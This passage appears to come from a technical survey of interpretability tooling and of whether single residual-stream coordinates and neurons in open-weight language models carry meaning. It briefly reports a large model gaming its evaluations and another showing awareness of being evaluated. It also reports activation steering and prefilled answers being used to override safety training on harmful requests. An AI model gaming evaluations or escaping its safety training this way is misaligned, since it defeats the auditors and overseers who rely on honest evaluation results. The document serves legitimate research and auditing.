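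The same code can run on someone else's hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Northeastern University runs with a supercomputing centre in Illinois, keeps open-weight models loaded. NNsight turns the experiment into a list of operations and sends the list to the server. The server carries out the operations as the model runs and returns only the values the user asked to save. Users share one copy of the model, but one user's changes don't affect the model for others.

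Version 0.8.4 of the library came out in November 2026. NDIF's *nnsight* documents how to run it remotely by adding one setting. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, remote access is free for researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or collaborator, while anyone can use the library on their own machine. The available models include Llama 3.1 405B, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises training checkpoints on demand. People who don't write code can use a browser version.

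### Fast inference software

Sampling 1,000 continuations for each of the 4,096 coordinates in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B would produce over four million in total, so generation speed matters. The software companies use to serve models to the public, such as vLLM, is much faster than standard research code but makes hooks harder to use.

vLLM mixes tokens from many requests in a single pass. A hook that adds 4 to coordinate 300 everywhere would alter other people's texts or the experimenter's own unaltered condition, so the software has to track which rows belong to which request. Large models also run in pieces on several GPUs, and the change has to reach every piece that needs it. To run faster, vLLM records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it, which bypasses ordinary hooks. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) solves this last problem by building the change into the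 recording.

*vLLM-Lens*, another plug-in, was 8 times as fast as the standard Transformers library and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research tool, in a test that read activations from a 30-billion-parameter model during 1,000 completions. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM running without reading activations. Its developers ran the benchmark on the cluster for which they had tuned the plug-in, and a newer version of NNsight was about as fast on a single GPU.

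These tools mostly accept a steering vector, and supplying αeᵢ changes only coordinate i. Neurons are harder to change, since vLLM-Lens handles only the residual stream. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, the software behind Neuronpedia. Interp-engine offers 34 standard points for reading and writing, and reaches over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Memory

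A model's weights take up (number of parameters) × (bits per parameter) / 8 bytes. The table lists this figure for four model sizes, along with the minimum number of 80 GB data-centre GPUs needed to hold the weights alone.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | GPUs | At 4 bits | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 203 GB | 3 |
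| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |

Activations and the stored results of the attention blocks need more memory on top, especially for long texts or large batches.

An individual with a 24 GB graphics card can run the whole experiment on Llama 3.1 8B without rounding its weights. A university group with a few data-centre GPUs can work on a 70-billion-parameter model, but for anything larger it needs several connected machines or a service such as NDIF. A well-funded laboratory can run the largest open-weight models. The vLLM-Lens developers ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on four machines with four H100 GPUs each, and tested lie-detection probes on 371 samples in under five minutes.

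Researchers have often studied much weaker models than they could in principle use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, even after much better open-weight models had appeared. They suspect engineering barriers are part of the reason. The survey predates the faster tools, so the gap may have narrowed.

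### Quantization and mixtures of experts

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, is the cheapest way to fit a large model into memory. But rounding the weights changes the model slightly, so a finding from one version may not hold in the other.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through Gemma-2-2B at several precisions and read the activations with one fixed sparse autoencoder. A feature counted as surviving if its activity across tokens correlated above 0.9 with its activity in the 16-bit model. Of the active features, 99 percent survived at 8 bits, 51 percent at 6 bits and 12 percent at 4 bits. The usual check, perplexity, measures prediction error and can miss some of this damage. At 7 bits, perplexity was slightly better than in the original model, even though 19 percent of the features had degraded. Duan used plain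 rounding, which made perplexity 46 percent worse at 4 bits, and more careful methods may do less damage.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Steering vectors computed separately in the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a model had cosine similarities of 0.945 to 0.990, or angles of 19 to 8 degrees. Both results can be right, because a steering vector averages over many prompts, which cancels much of the rounding noise, whereas Duan compared features token by token.

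A high cosine similarity isn't proof that a direction survived, however, because two estimates of the same direction already differ by chance. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates how well two estimates from separate halves of the prompts should agree:

expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts in each of the two groups, d is the number of coordinates, and ρ is the distance between the group averages, measured in units of a coordinate's typical spread within a group. For the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 89 prompts per group, the formula gives a cosine of 0.982. The cosine between the 16-bit and 4-bit directions was 0.965, compared with 0.980 between directions computed from two halves of the prompts in the 4-bit model. This gap was three times the variation between random splits,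 so the direction had changed. Varshney detected no change at 8 bits.

None of this work tested single coordinates. Each coordinate keeps its index after rounding, but if concept directions rotate by 15 degrees relative to the axes, a coordinate's contribution to each concept changes. It seems safest to run both conditions at the same precision and to repeat any finding from a 4-bit model at 8 or 16 bits.

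Many of the largest open-weight models are also mixtures of experts, in which a small change can have an abrupt effect. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes the mechanism. A router holds one vector wₑ for each expert e, computes the score wₑ·x for a token's vector x, and sends the token only to the k experts with the highest scores. In Mixtral-8×7B, each token goes to two of eight experts in each of 32 layers.

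Adding α to coordinate i of x raises an expert's score by α times entry i of wₑ. Suppose the second- and third-ranked experts score 1.00 and 0.90, and their entries in place i are 0 and 0.03. With α = 4, the third expert's score rises to 1.02 and it displaces the second, so a different MLP processes the token. The resulting text may then depend more on the swap than on anything the coordinate represents. Recording which experts run in each condition would show whether a swap occurred. If the router doesn't select an expert for a token, that expert's neurons also have no values to change for that token.

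### Access for auditors

The same levels of access come up in the debate over how outsiders should examine AI systems for risks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can confirm the failures they find, but can say little about failures that no test prompt triggered. There are too many possible inputs to cover, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. With internal access, auditors can search for failures with gradients, retrain the model to uncover dormant abilities, and alter activations directly, which the paper notes can provoke some failures more easily than searching for the right prompt.

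Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users' politics. Without access to the model's activations, the auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery. With access, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can tell from the activations if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers than finding no flattery in a sample of them. But a weak classifier might miss information that the model uses.

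The main objection is security. Leaked weights could expose a developer's trade secrets and give others a model to misuse, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that even partial access to internals can reveal details of the architecture. To address this, Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces that run an auditor's code without releasing the weights, visits to secure rooms at the developer's premises, and confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They concede that building an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem, because someone who can read enough activations may be able to reconstruct weights. NDIF shows that remote access works technically, but it has much less to protect because the weights of the models it hosts are already public.

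*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the necessary minimum. They carry less risk, work for any architecture, and test the system as it will behave in use. Results from Mishra and colleagues lend some support to the last point. They tested a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had trained to withstand disturbances of its activations. Forcing answers to begin with "Here" worked on 93 percent of harmful requests to the ordinary model. That method never worked on the specially trained version, but steering still succeeded 91 percent of the time. The steering figure would greatly overstate the danger of a closed service, where users cannot steer, but it is the relevant one for an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights and apply the change. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues caution that tools like theirs could help people exploit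 a model's weaknesses.

The right level of access depends on what the audit is meant to establish. Black-box tests work well for finding out what today's users can get out of a service. They give much weaker evidence about how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried, and internal access is worth its risks mainly for predicting that behavior. In practice, developers decide how much access auditors get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals as highly limited, with deeper access for a few government institutes and non-profit evaluators.

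### From open models to closed ones

Outsiders can rarely repeat the experiment on a closed frontier model, so they have to ask how much of what they learn from open models applies to closed ones. A finding about a particular coordinate doesn't carry over, because coordinate 300 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has no counterpart in a model with a different width and training run.

More general findings, such as the claim that stored axes are somewhat more meaningful than random ones, are more likely to transfer to closed models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the labs knows whether recent results on neurons hold for models with non-public architectures, but expects at least some to transfer if the architectures don't change too much. That expectation is reasonable for methods, since a lab can run the same hooks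 on its own model, but weaker for results, because a closed model may normalize, route or combine its layers in ways that change what a coordinate does.

Some evidence suggests that prompts transfer from open models to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had optimized on open models. But these models had learned from similar text, and a prompt can work on two of them even if their axes aren't similar.

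Model size is a separate obstacle, even among open models. The vLLM-Lens announcement cites work that found GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gaming its evaluations, and Kimi K2.5 showing awareness that it was being evaluated, while smaller models did neither. An experimenter limited to models with 8 billion parameters could not have studied the internal basis of either behaviour. A result that holds across several open-weight families and becomes more consistent as models get larger is therefore a much better guide to closed models than a striking result from a single small model.

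## Whether single residual-stream coordinates carry meaning

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can add 4 to coordinate 300 of its residual stream and read the output. But coordinate 300 may not stand for anything, and simple mathematics gives a reason to suspect that it doesn't.

### The rotation argument

As noted earlier, rotating the stream and counter-rotating the matrices around it leaves a model's text unchanged, once someone has merged the learned normalization factors into those matrices. To see why, let R be the rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Three things change:

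- Every vector h in the stream becomes Rh.
- Every matrix A that reads from the stream becomes ARᵀ.
- Every matrix B that writes to the stream becomes RB.

A block that used to compute Ah now computes ARᵀRh, which equals Ah. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so normalization still divides by the same number.

Coordinate 300 of the new model is a weighted mix of all the old coordinates. If the old coordinate 300 stood for politeness, probably no coordinate of the new model does. The two models produce identical text, so their behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to the other. Infinitely many such models exist, and in nearly all of them each coordinate carries a small part of any given concept.

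In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated all the matrices in a model with 200 million parameters. This changed its prediction error of about 3.02 nats by far less than retraining the model from a different random start would.

The argument shows that many equivalent models exist, but not which of them training produces. Some coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. In the stream of the 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in each layer exceeded a threshold for extreme values. If training were equally likely to produce any of the equivalent models, large features would be spread thinly over the coordinates and none would stand out.

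Elhage and colleagues measure this imbalance with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. If the axes are arbitrary, the coordinates of a single stream vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Setting ten of 4,096 such coordinates to 20 standard deviations raises the kurtosis to about 100. The kurtosis of the real vectors was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the axes were randomly rotated.

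### What makes the axes unequal

The extreme values remained, and were if anything more extreme, when Elhage and colleagues retrained the model without the parts of normalization that might explain them. Normalization multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and an older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of all the coordinates. The retrained model instead used a single factor for the whole vector.

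They also tested whether rounding in the computer's arithmetic caused the imbalance. They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, so that the two used different axes. The model learned as well as usual. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, while the extreme values appeared in the layers' axes. So transformers don't need special stream axes to work well, and the imbalance seems to be a side effect of how they learn.

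By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the most common method for training language models. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to compute each step. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 0.1). Plain gradient descent steps almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount and so runs along the diagonal. If we describe the same weights in axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (7.1, −7.0), and Adam's step runs along the original first axis. Adam's step therefore depends on which axes we use, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

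In one model with 12 million parameters, kurtosis rose past 100 when the model was trained with Adam but stayed near 3 with gradient descent plus momentum, which treats all directions alike. The second method took about 16 times as many training steps.

Adam also seems to benefit from the usual axes of weight space. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well when that space is randomly rotated. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reported a 16 percent slowdown for GPT-2.

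Other optimizers may leave the axes closer to arbitrary. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies a much simpler model, a product of two matrices, and shows that gradient descent and Muon, a newer optimizer, preserve its rotational symmetry while Adam does not. If the same holds for transformers, findings about the coordinates of a model trained with Adam may not apply to one trained with Muon.

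Kurtosis measures only size, however. A coordinate could be enormous in every text and tell us nothing about any of them.

### Matching axes with other models, brains and grammar

De Varda and colleagues tested whether the stored axes of 12 models carry meaning by comparing them with things outside the models. The models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and three are Mamba models, which are not transformers.

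To compare pairs of models, researchers ran the same 627 sentences through both models and averaged each coordinate over each sentence's tokens, which gave every coordinate a profile of 627 numbers. For each coordinate in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the coordinate in the other model with the most similar profile, then measured the correlation between the two on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's axes. If the stored axes were arbitrary, rotating them would make no difference.

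The average correlation was 0.27 with the stored axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is small, roughly 7 percent of shared variation versus 6, but the stored axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and data order had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much.

Rotated axes probably match so well because sentences differ mainly along a limited number of directions. Among hundreds of random axes, at least one will usually point roughly in the direction a given coordinate follows. A good match between two coordinates is therefore weak evidence that either is special, unless it is better than the matches found with rotated axes.

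Rotation also worsened the match with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The correlation between a voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) and its best-matching coordinate fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. For linguistic properties, the stored axes' advantage over rotated ones ranged from 0.018 for grammatical correctness to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people associate words with senses such as sight and taste.

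De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to match each target. For linguistic properties, the best rotations reached correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, far above those of the stored axes. One rotation shared by all 16 language tasks did about as well as a separate one for each, so a single set of axes could represent all these properties much better than the stored axes do. But finding that rotation took labelled examples, so it doesn't help someone who has no idea what a model's axes might mean.

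The gap was smaller for the brain data. In one experiment, the correlations across all voxels in the brain's language areas were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for stored axes and 0.057 for the best rotation, so the stored axes scored about a third of the way from the random axes to the best rotation.

### How the advantage arises, and what it is good for

De Varda and colleagues tracked the advantage of the stored axes through 29 checkpoints of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint they compared two models of the same size trained from different random starts. The advantage averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. The largest increase came after the first 60 billion tokens, and the advantage was still growing at the last checkpoint. Models trained for longer might therefore have more meaningful axes, though none of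 the 12 models is large enough to test this for current systems.

One possible explanation involves both Adam and MLP neurons, whose axes are special by design. If a stream coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it may reflect whatever those neurons respond to. The researchers suggest this but did not test it.

The researchers tested how many coordinates are needed to read a property from the stream. They rescaled the coordinates to vary equally, fitted a linear formula that predicts each property from all of them, and looked at how evenly the weight was distributed. In every model, a few stored coordinates carried more of the weight than a few rotated ones would. This is useful to someone who wants a compact detector, but it doesn't show that the model's later layers use those coordinates, because the formula isn't part of the model.

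De Varda and colleagues call the stored axes "partially canonical", which is a much weaker claim than one axis for each concept. Suppose, for example, that a concept's direction in a 4,096-coordinate stream has an entry of 0.1 at coordinate 300, where an even spread would give 1/64. That coordinate is then about six times as closely tied to the concept as a typical random axis, and a test like theirs could well detect the difference.

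But if the stream varies equally in all directions, only 0.1², or 1 percent, of the variation in coordinate 300 comes from the concept. Raising the coordinate by 1 moves the activation 0.1 along the concept and 0.995 in unrelated directions, so samples from the altered model will mostly show the effects of those other directions. An axis can therefore be statistically special and still be nearly useless for controlling the concept.

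The stored axes may be especially far from the optimum in language models. De Varda and colleagues note that they come much closer to it in vision networks and the brain's sensory areas. They suggest that a language model has to represent grammar, word meaning and reasoning in the same vector, which leaves less room for dedicated axes.

### Outlier coordinates and frequent words

Coordinates with extreme values are the best candidates for exceptions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for them in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked the absolute values of all coordinates over 50,000 Wikipedia passages and called a coordinate an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1 percent. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers.

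They then set all of a model's outliers to zero and counted how often it still predicted the next word correctly.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, unaltered | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
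| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers made predictions worse and more varied, because the models predicted common words less often. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, Llama 3 8B predicted just 150 different tokens, mostly "in", "and", commas and opening brackets. These coordinates seem to make a model predict frequent words when it is uncertain.

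Pythia's 36 outlier coordinates favor common words almost regardless of context. Together they add about 5 to the logit of "the", even where the model goes on to write "States", so the other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh them there. Pythia began favoring common words before most of the outliers appeared. After 500 training steps, it was already overusing words like "the" and "of" but had only one outlier. It had 22 by step 3,000 and 38 by step 4,000.

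This is good evidence that some stream coordinates have an identifiable function, but it concerns word frequency, and the coordinates perform it as a group. If the 36 outliers in Pythia contributed equally, each would add only 0.14 to the logit of "the", multiplying its odds by 1.15. Macocco and colleagues didn't change them one at a time, so a few may contribute much more.

In the control, zeroing the same number of random coordinates in the last layer never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. If removing 36 ordinary coordinates barely affects a model's performance, modestly changing one of them is unlikely to show in the samples.

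OPT 13B shows that examining coordinates in isolation can be misleading. With only its four outlier coordinates left, the model predicted "I" for 92 percent of the passages. This doesn't make them first-person coordinates, since zeroing them barely affected accuracy, and in the intact model their contributions to the logit of "I" nearly cancelled out. "I" seems to be the model's default prediction when almost all other information is removed.

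Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for other coordinates that stand out because a layer's attention block reads or writes them with unusually large weights. In Llama 2 7B, the attention blocks of all 32 layers write unusually strongly to coordinate 1512 and read as strongly from coordinate 2533 when computing the queries used to select information from earlier tokens. The large weights suggest that these coordinates matter, but don't show what information they carry. An experimenter should at least check whether a chosen coordinate is one of these outliers, because an outlier's behaviour is weak evidence about the thousands of ordinary coordinates.

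### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla and colleagues make a much stronger claim for stored coordinates. Their method, Bag of Dims, keeps only the sign of each coordinate. They ran each vocabulary token through the model by itself, recorded the signs, and looked for coordinates whose sign differs between a concept's words and the rest of the vocabulary.

If a coordinate is positive for a share p of the concept's words and a share q of all other tokens, its score is

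(1 + |p − q|) / 2

A score of 0.5 means the sign carries no information about the concept, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. For about 175 concepts in four models, the best single coordinate averaged 0.85 to 0.88. Because the best of thousands of coordinates will look good by chance, the search was repeated for random sets of 50 tokens, and the best coordinate for those seldom scored above 0.65.

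A coordinate with a score of 0.875 can help to find animal words and still be poorly described as "animal". It could get that score by being positive for 95 percent of 50 animal words and 20 percent of all other tokens. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so the coordinate would be positive for 48 of the animal words and some 52,000 other tokens. Fewer than one in a thousand of the tokens with a positive sign would come from the animal list.

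Combining many coordinates solves this problem. Nalagatla and colleagues count how many of a concept's coordinates have the expected sign, and this count almost perfectly separates the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. Signs alone also preserve much of the model's prediction. When the researchers replaced every coordinate of the final vector with its sign, +1 or −1, the original top token stayed among the top five for 56 to 94 percent of prompts. It never stayed in the top five when they shuffled the signs among the coordinates.

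These results don't show that the stored axes are special, however. If a vector's coordinates follow a bell curve, replacing each with its sign turns the vector by only about 37 degrees, whichever axes we use. Signs also preserve similarity in any axes. For example, two vectors 60 degrees apart will differ in sign on about a third of randomly chosen axes. Shuffling the signs destroys the vector's direction, so we should expect shuffled signs to fail. A better control would rotate the stream at random before taking the signs. De Varda and colleagues found only a small advantage for stored axes, so sign patterns in rotated axes might work almost as well.

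### Different coordinates for reading and writing

For someone who wants to change a coordinate, the most useful result of the sign experiments is that the coordinates that best detect a concept are not generally those that contribute most consistently to the logits of its words. Nalagatla and colleagues ranked coordinates both ways, using the signs of the summed unembedding vectors of the concept's words for the second ranking. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.11.

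Part of the mismatch may come from depth. In three of the models, the detecting coordinates came from about three-quarters of the way through the network, while the unembedding acts at the end. In the fourth, Gemma, both measurements used the last layer, and the correlation was the highest of the four but still only 0.11. A label based on the texts that activate a coordinate is therefore a poor guide to what the model will write when someone changes that coordinate.

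As described earlier, flipping the signs of a concept's detecting coordinates lowered the logits of its words, but only once the number of flips passed roughly 200 to 500. The detailed results add some qualifications:

- Forcing the signs toward the concept did not reliably raise its logits. These coordinates mostly have the expected sign already when the concept is present.
- In the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, flips had no effect at layer 48 but worked at layer 60. Nalagatla and colleagues think the later layers restore the original signs from the earlier text.
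- Random flips weren't always harmless. For country names in Mistral 7B, flipping the concept's coordinates lowered the logits by 6.2, and flipping equally many random ones lowered them by 3.9. For the same concept in Gemma, the figures were 24.5 and 4.3.
- Two of the 20 combinations of model and concept didn't respond as expected. In Qwen3-32B, the logits of country names rose slightly.

To bring a concept into the text, Nalagatla and colleagues had to change the numbers that each attention block combines into its output, instead of the residual stream's coordinates. In Gemma, they changed up to 200 of these numbers in each of 14 layers, for a maximum of 2,800. With this method, the opening "Yesterday I went to the" led to a supermarket when the target concept was food and to a shooting range when it was weapons. Success ranged from 15 of 16 attempts for food to 7 of 16 for parts of the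 body.

Even a method that treats each coordinate as a separate unit of meaning needs hundreds of coordinates to suppress a concept, and a different, larger set of numbers to produce a concept. This doesn't support the idea that changing a single coordinate will do either.

### Adding part of a "wedding" vector

In an older experiment, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) varied the number of coordinates they changed. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, they made a steering vector for GPT-2-XL by subtracting the residual stream for a blank from the stream for the word "weddings". Adding four times this vector at layer 6 makes the model write about weddings. They then added only the first 160 of the vector's 1,600 entries, then the first 320, and so on. At each step they generated 100 continuations of each of six prompts and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon".

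Talk of weddings increased fairly smoothly as more of the vector's entries were included. Turner and colleagues had expected half a vector not to work, because it should point in a very different direction from the whole. But if the wedding feature is spread evenly, the first half of the vector is only 45 degrees away from the whole and provides half the push along the original direction. An unrelated vector would be close to 90 degrees away and provide almost none. An evenly spread feature should therefore produce a smooth rise, whereas a single coordinate that stood for weddings should have produced a jump when it was included.

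One prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", didn't fit the pattern. Adding the first 1,120 entries produced more wedding words than adding all 1,600. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the feature is aligned with particular axes. This seems weak evidence, because the last 480 entries might contain other differences between "weddings" and a blank that make wedding words less likely, or the full vector might be too strong for this prompt. Adding the entries in several random orders would help settle this. If particular coordinates matter, the count should jump or fall whenever they are added.

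If the vector is spread evenly, each of its 1,600 entries supplies 1/1,600 of its push along the wedding direction. To match the whole vector along that direction, a single coordinate would have to move by 40 times the vector's length. Normalization would then leave almost nothing of the original text in the stream.

Turner and colleagues also tried random vectors, which are a reasonable model of an ordinary coordinate if the axes are close to arbitrary. A random vector of the same length as their anger vector did not visibly change what the text was about, but it changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. So a large change in the probabilities doesn't show that a direction has a theme.

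### Axes found by search

Since the stored axes are a poor place to look for single meanings, many researchers search for better ones. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for directions with a large effect. Their method, often called MELBO, adds a vector θ of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent to maximize

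Σ ‖z(θ) − z(0)‖

where z(θ) is the stream at a later layer with the vector added, z(0) is the stream without it, and the sum runs over token positions. (The full version also raises the terms to adjustable powers.) Requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones yields a series of different directions. The researcher then samples text with each one and tries to describe the result.

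The search needs no labels and can work with a single prompt. Some of the vectors overrode a model's safety training, and others brought out behaviour that had been hidden behind a trigger. But the method selects for the size of the effect, not for meaning, so some vectors may have no effect that a reader could describe. It does solve the problem of weak effects, because by construction these vectors change the later layers much more than an arbitrary coordinate would at the same length.

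Sparse autoencoders select for something else. Training adjusts the autoencoder to keep a sum of two terms small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fⱼ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation x as x̂. The second penalizes active entries fⱼ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries.) Neither term rewards an entry for changing the model's output in an understandable way.

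That may be one reason autoencoder entries were not competitive at either detecting or steering concepts in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods for both tasks in two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, differences between average activations were among the best methods. Losing to a prompt matters little to someone who wants to know what an internal direction does, because prompting doesn't show this. The weak detection results are more worrying, because people usually label an entry by the texts it detects.

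Nalagatla and colleagues classified documents using either the best single entry learned by an autoencoder or the best single sign pattern over stored coordinates. The autoencoder entry was more accurate (0.89 against 0.84), but the difference disappeared when they used 50 of each. Removing one entry also damaged its own class slightly more than the others, while removing one sign pattern had no such effect. Each sign pattern already combines many coordinates, so a single stored coordinate would probably do even worse.

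*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores each entry separately for how well it captures a pattern in the input and how clearly it affects the output. Few entries score highly on both, much the same split that Nalagatla and colleagues found between reading and writing coordinates. Discarding entries with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. For both stored and learned axes, finding out what a change does to the text requires making the change and examining the output.

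## Whether single neurons carry meaning

A neuron is a better candidate for a single meaning than a coordinate of the residual stream, because the model computes each neuron's activation separately and each neuron has its own output vector. GPT-2 computes each activation from one weighted sum of the stream, but most newer open-weight models use two weighted sums, which makes the activations harder to interpret.

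### How a gated neuron works

The Llama, Qwen and OLMo models use a design called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a tool for inspecting neurons of this kind and write out the calculation for a single one. Each neuron has three learned vectors, p, q and w, all as long as the stream. If x is the normalized stream vector at some token, the model does the following:

1. It computes the gate value, g = p·x.
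2. It passes the gate value through a curve, Swish(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). Large positive numbers come out almost unchanged, while negative ones come out as small negative numbers, never below −0.28.
3. It computes the second weighted sum, called the up-projection, u = q·x.
4. It multiplies the two results to get the activation, h = Swish(g)·u.
5. It adds h·w to the residual stream.

A GPT-2 neuron's activation is often slightly negative but never falls below about −0.17, whereas a SwiGLU neuron's can be strongly negative because u can have either sign while the gate is open.

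| Gate value g | Up-projection u | Activation h | What the model adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 | 5.3·w |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 | −5.3·w |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 | 0.7·w |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 | −0.7·w |

The texts behind the first two rows push the output in opposite directions, so a neuron can have one effect when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Many researchers therefore describe the two signs, or poles, separately.

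Training determines arbitrarily which pole of a neuron is positive. Reversing the signs of both q and the output vector w would change the sign of every activation, but the model would write exactly the same text. Doubling q and halving w would double every activation, also without changing the text. Activations of 5 in two different neurons are therefore not comparable, and anyone who reports adding 22 to a neuron should also give the length of its output vector.

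Gerstner and Schütze examine a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector nearly matches the unembedding vector of "again". Its p and q both point in roughly the opposite direction. Because p and q are similar, they expected g and u to share a sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive. But when they ran the model on about 20 million tokens, the gate was open and u was negative in 67.7 percent of cases, so the neuron lowered the score of "again". The strongest examples of this mostly came just before other adverbs, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze see no obvious link between these examples and "again", although lowering its score would make sense where another adverb fits better.

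In another 17 percent of cases, g and u were both negative. The strongest examples among these were texts in which "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". So the neuron's most interpretable function appears when its gate is nearly closed (third row of the table). A tool that listed only the largest positive activations would have missed this function and shown texts with no visible pattern.

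### Editing a neuron and editing a coordinate

Rotating the neurons changes the model's text, but rotating the stream need not. Suppose two simplified neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, and a curve that sets negative numbers to zero. The curve turns the sums into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the sums become 1.41 and 0, the curve changes neither, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The results differ, so the rotated neurons are not interchangeable with the originals.

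Raising a neuron's activation by δ adds the vector δ·w to the stream, whatever the text. The model itself adds multiples of w whenever the neuron is active, so the later layers have been trained to handle it. Raising a stream coordinate, by contrast, adds a vector that no part of the model normally writes on its own. An experimenter can also multiply w by the unembedding matrix, before running the model, to see which tokens w directly promotes.

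The same vector can have different effects when scaled to different lengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different lengths. Hewitt optimized the vector to do this, so neurons may behave more consistently, but the result is another reason to try several values of δ before naming a neuron.

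Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* is the largest published set of single-neuron edits. The developers asked Qwen3-8B "Who are you?" twice for each of its 442,368 neurons, once with the neuron's output vector added to the residual stream and once with it subtracted. The unaltered model answers that it is Qwen. In 34,220 of the 884,736 altered replies, about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 was added.

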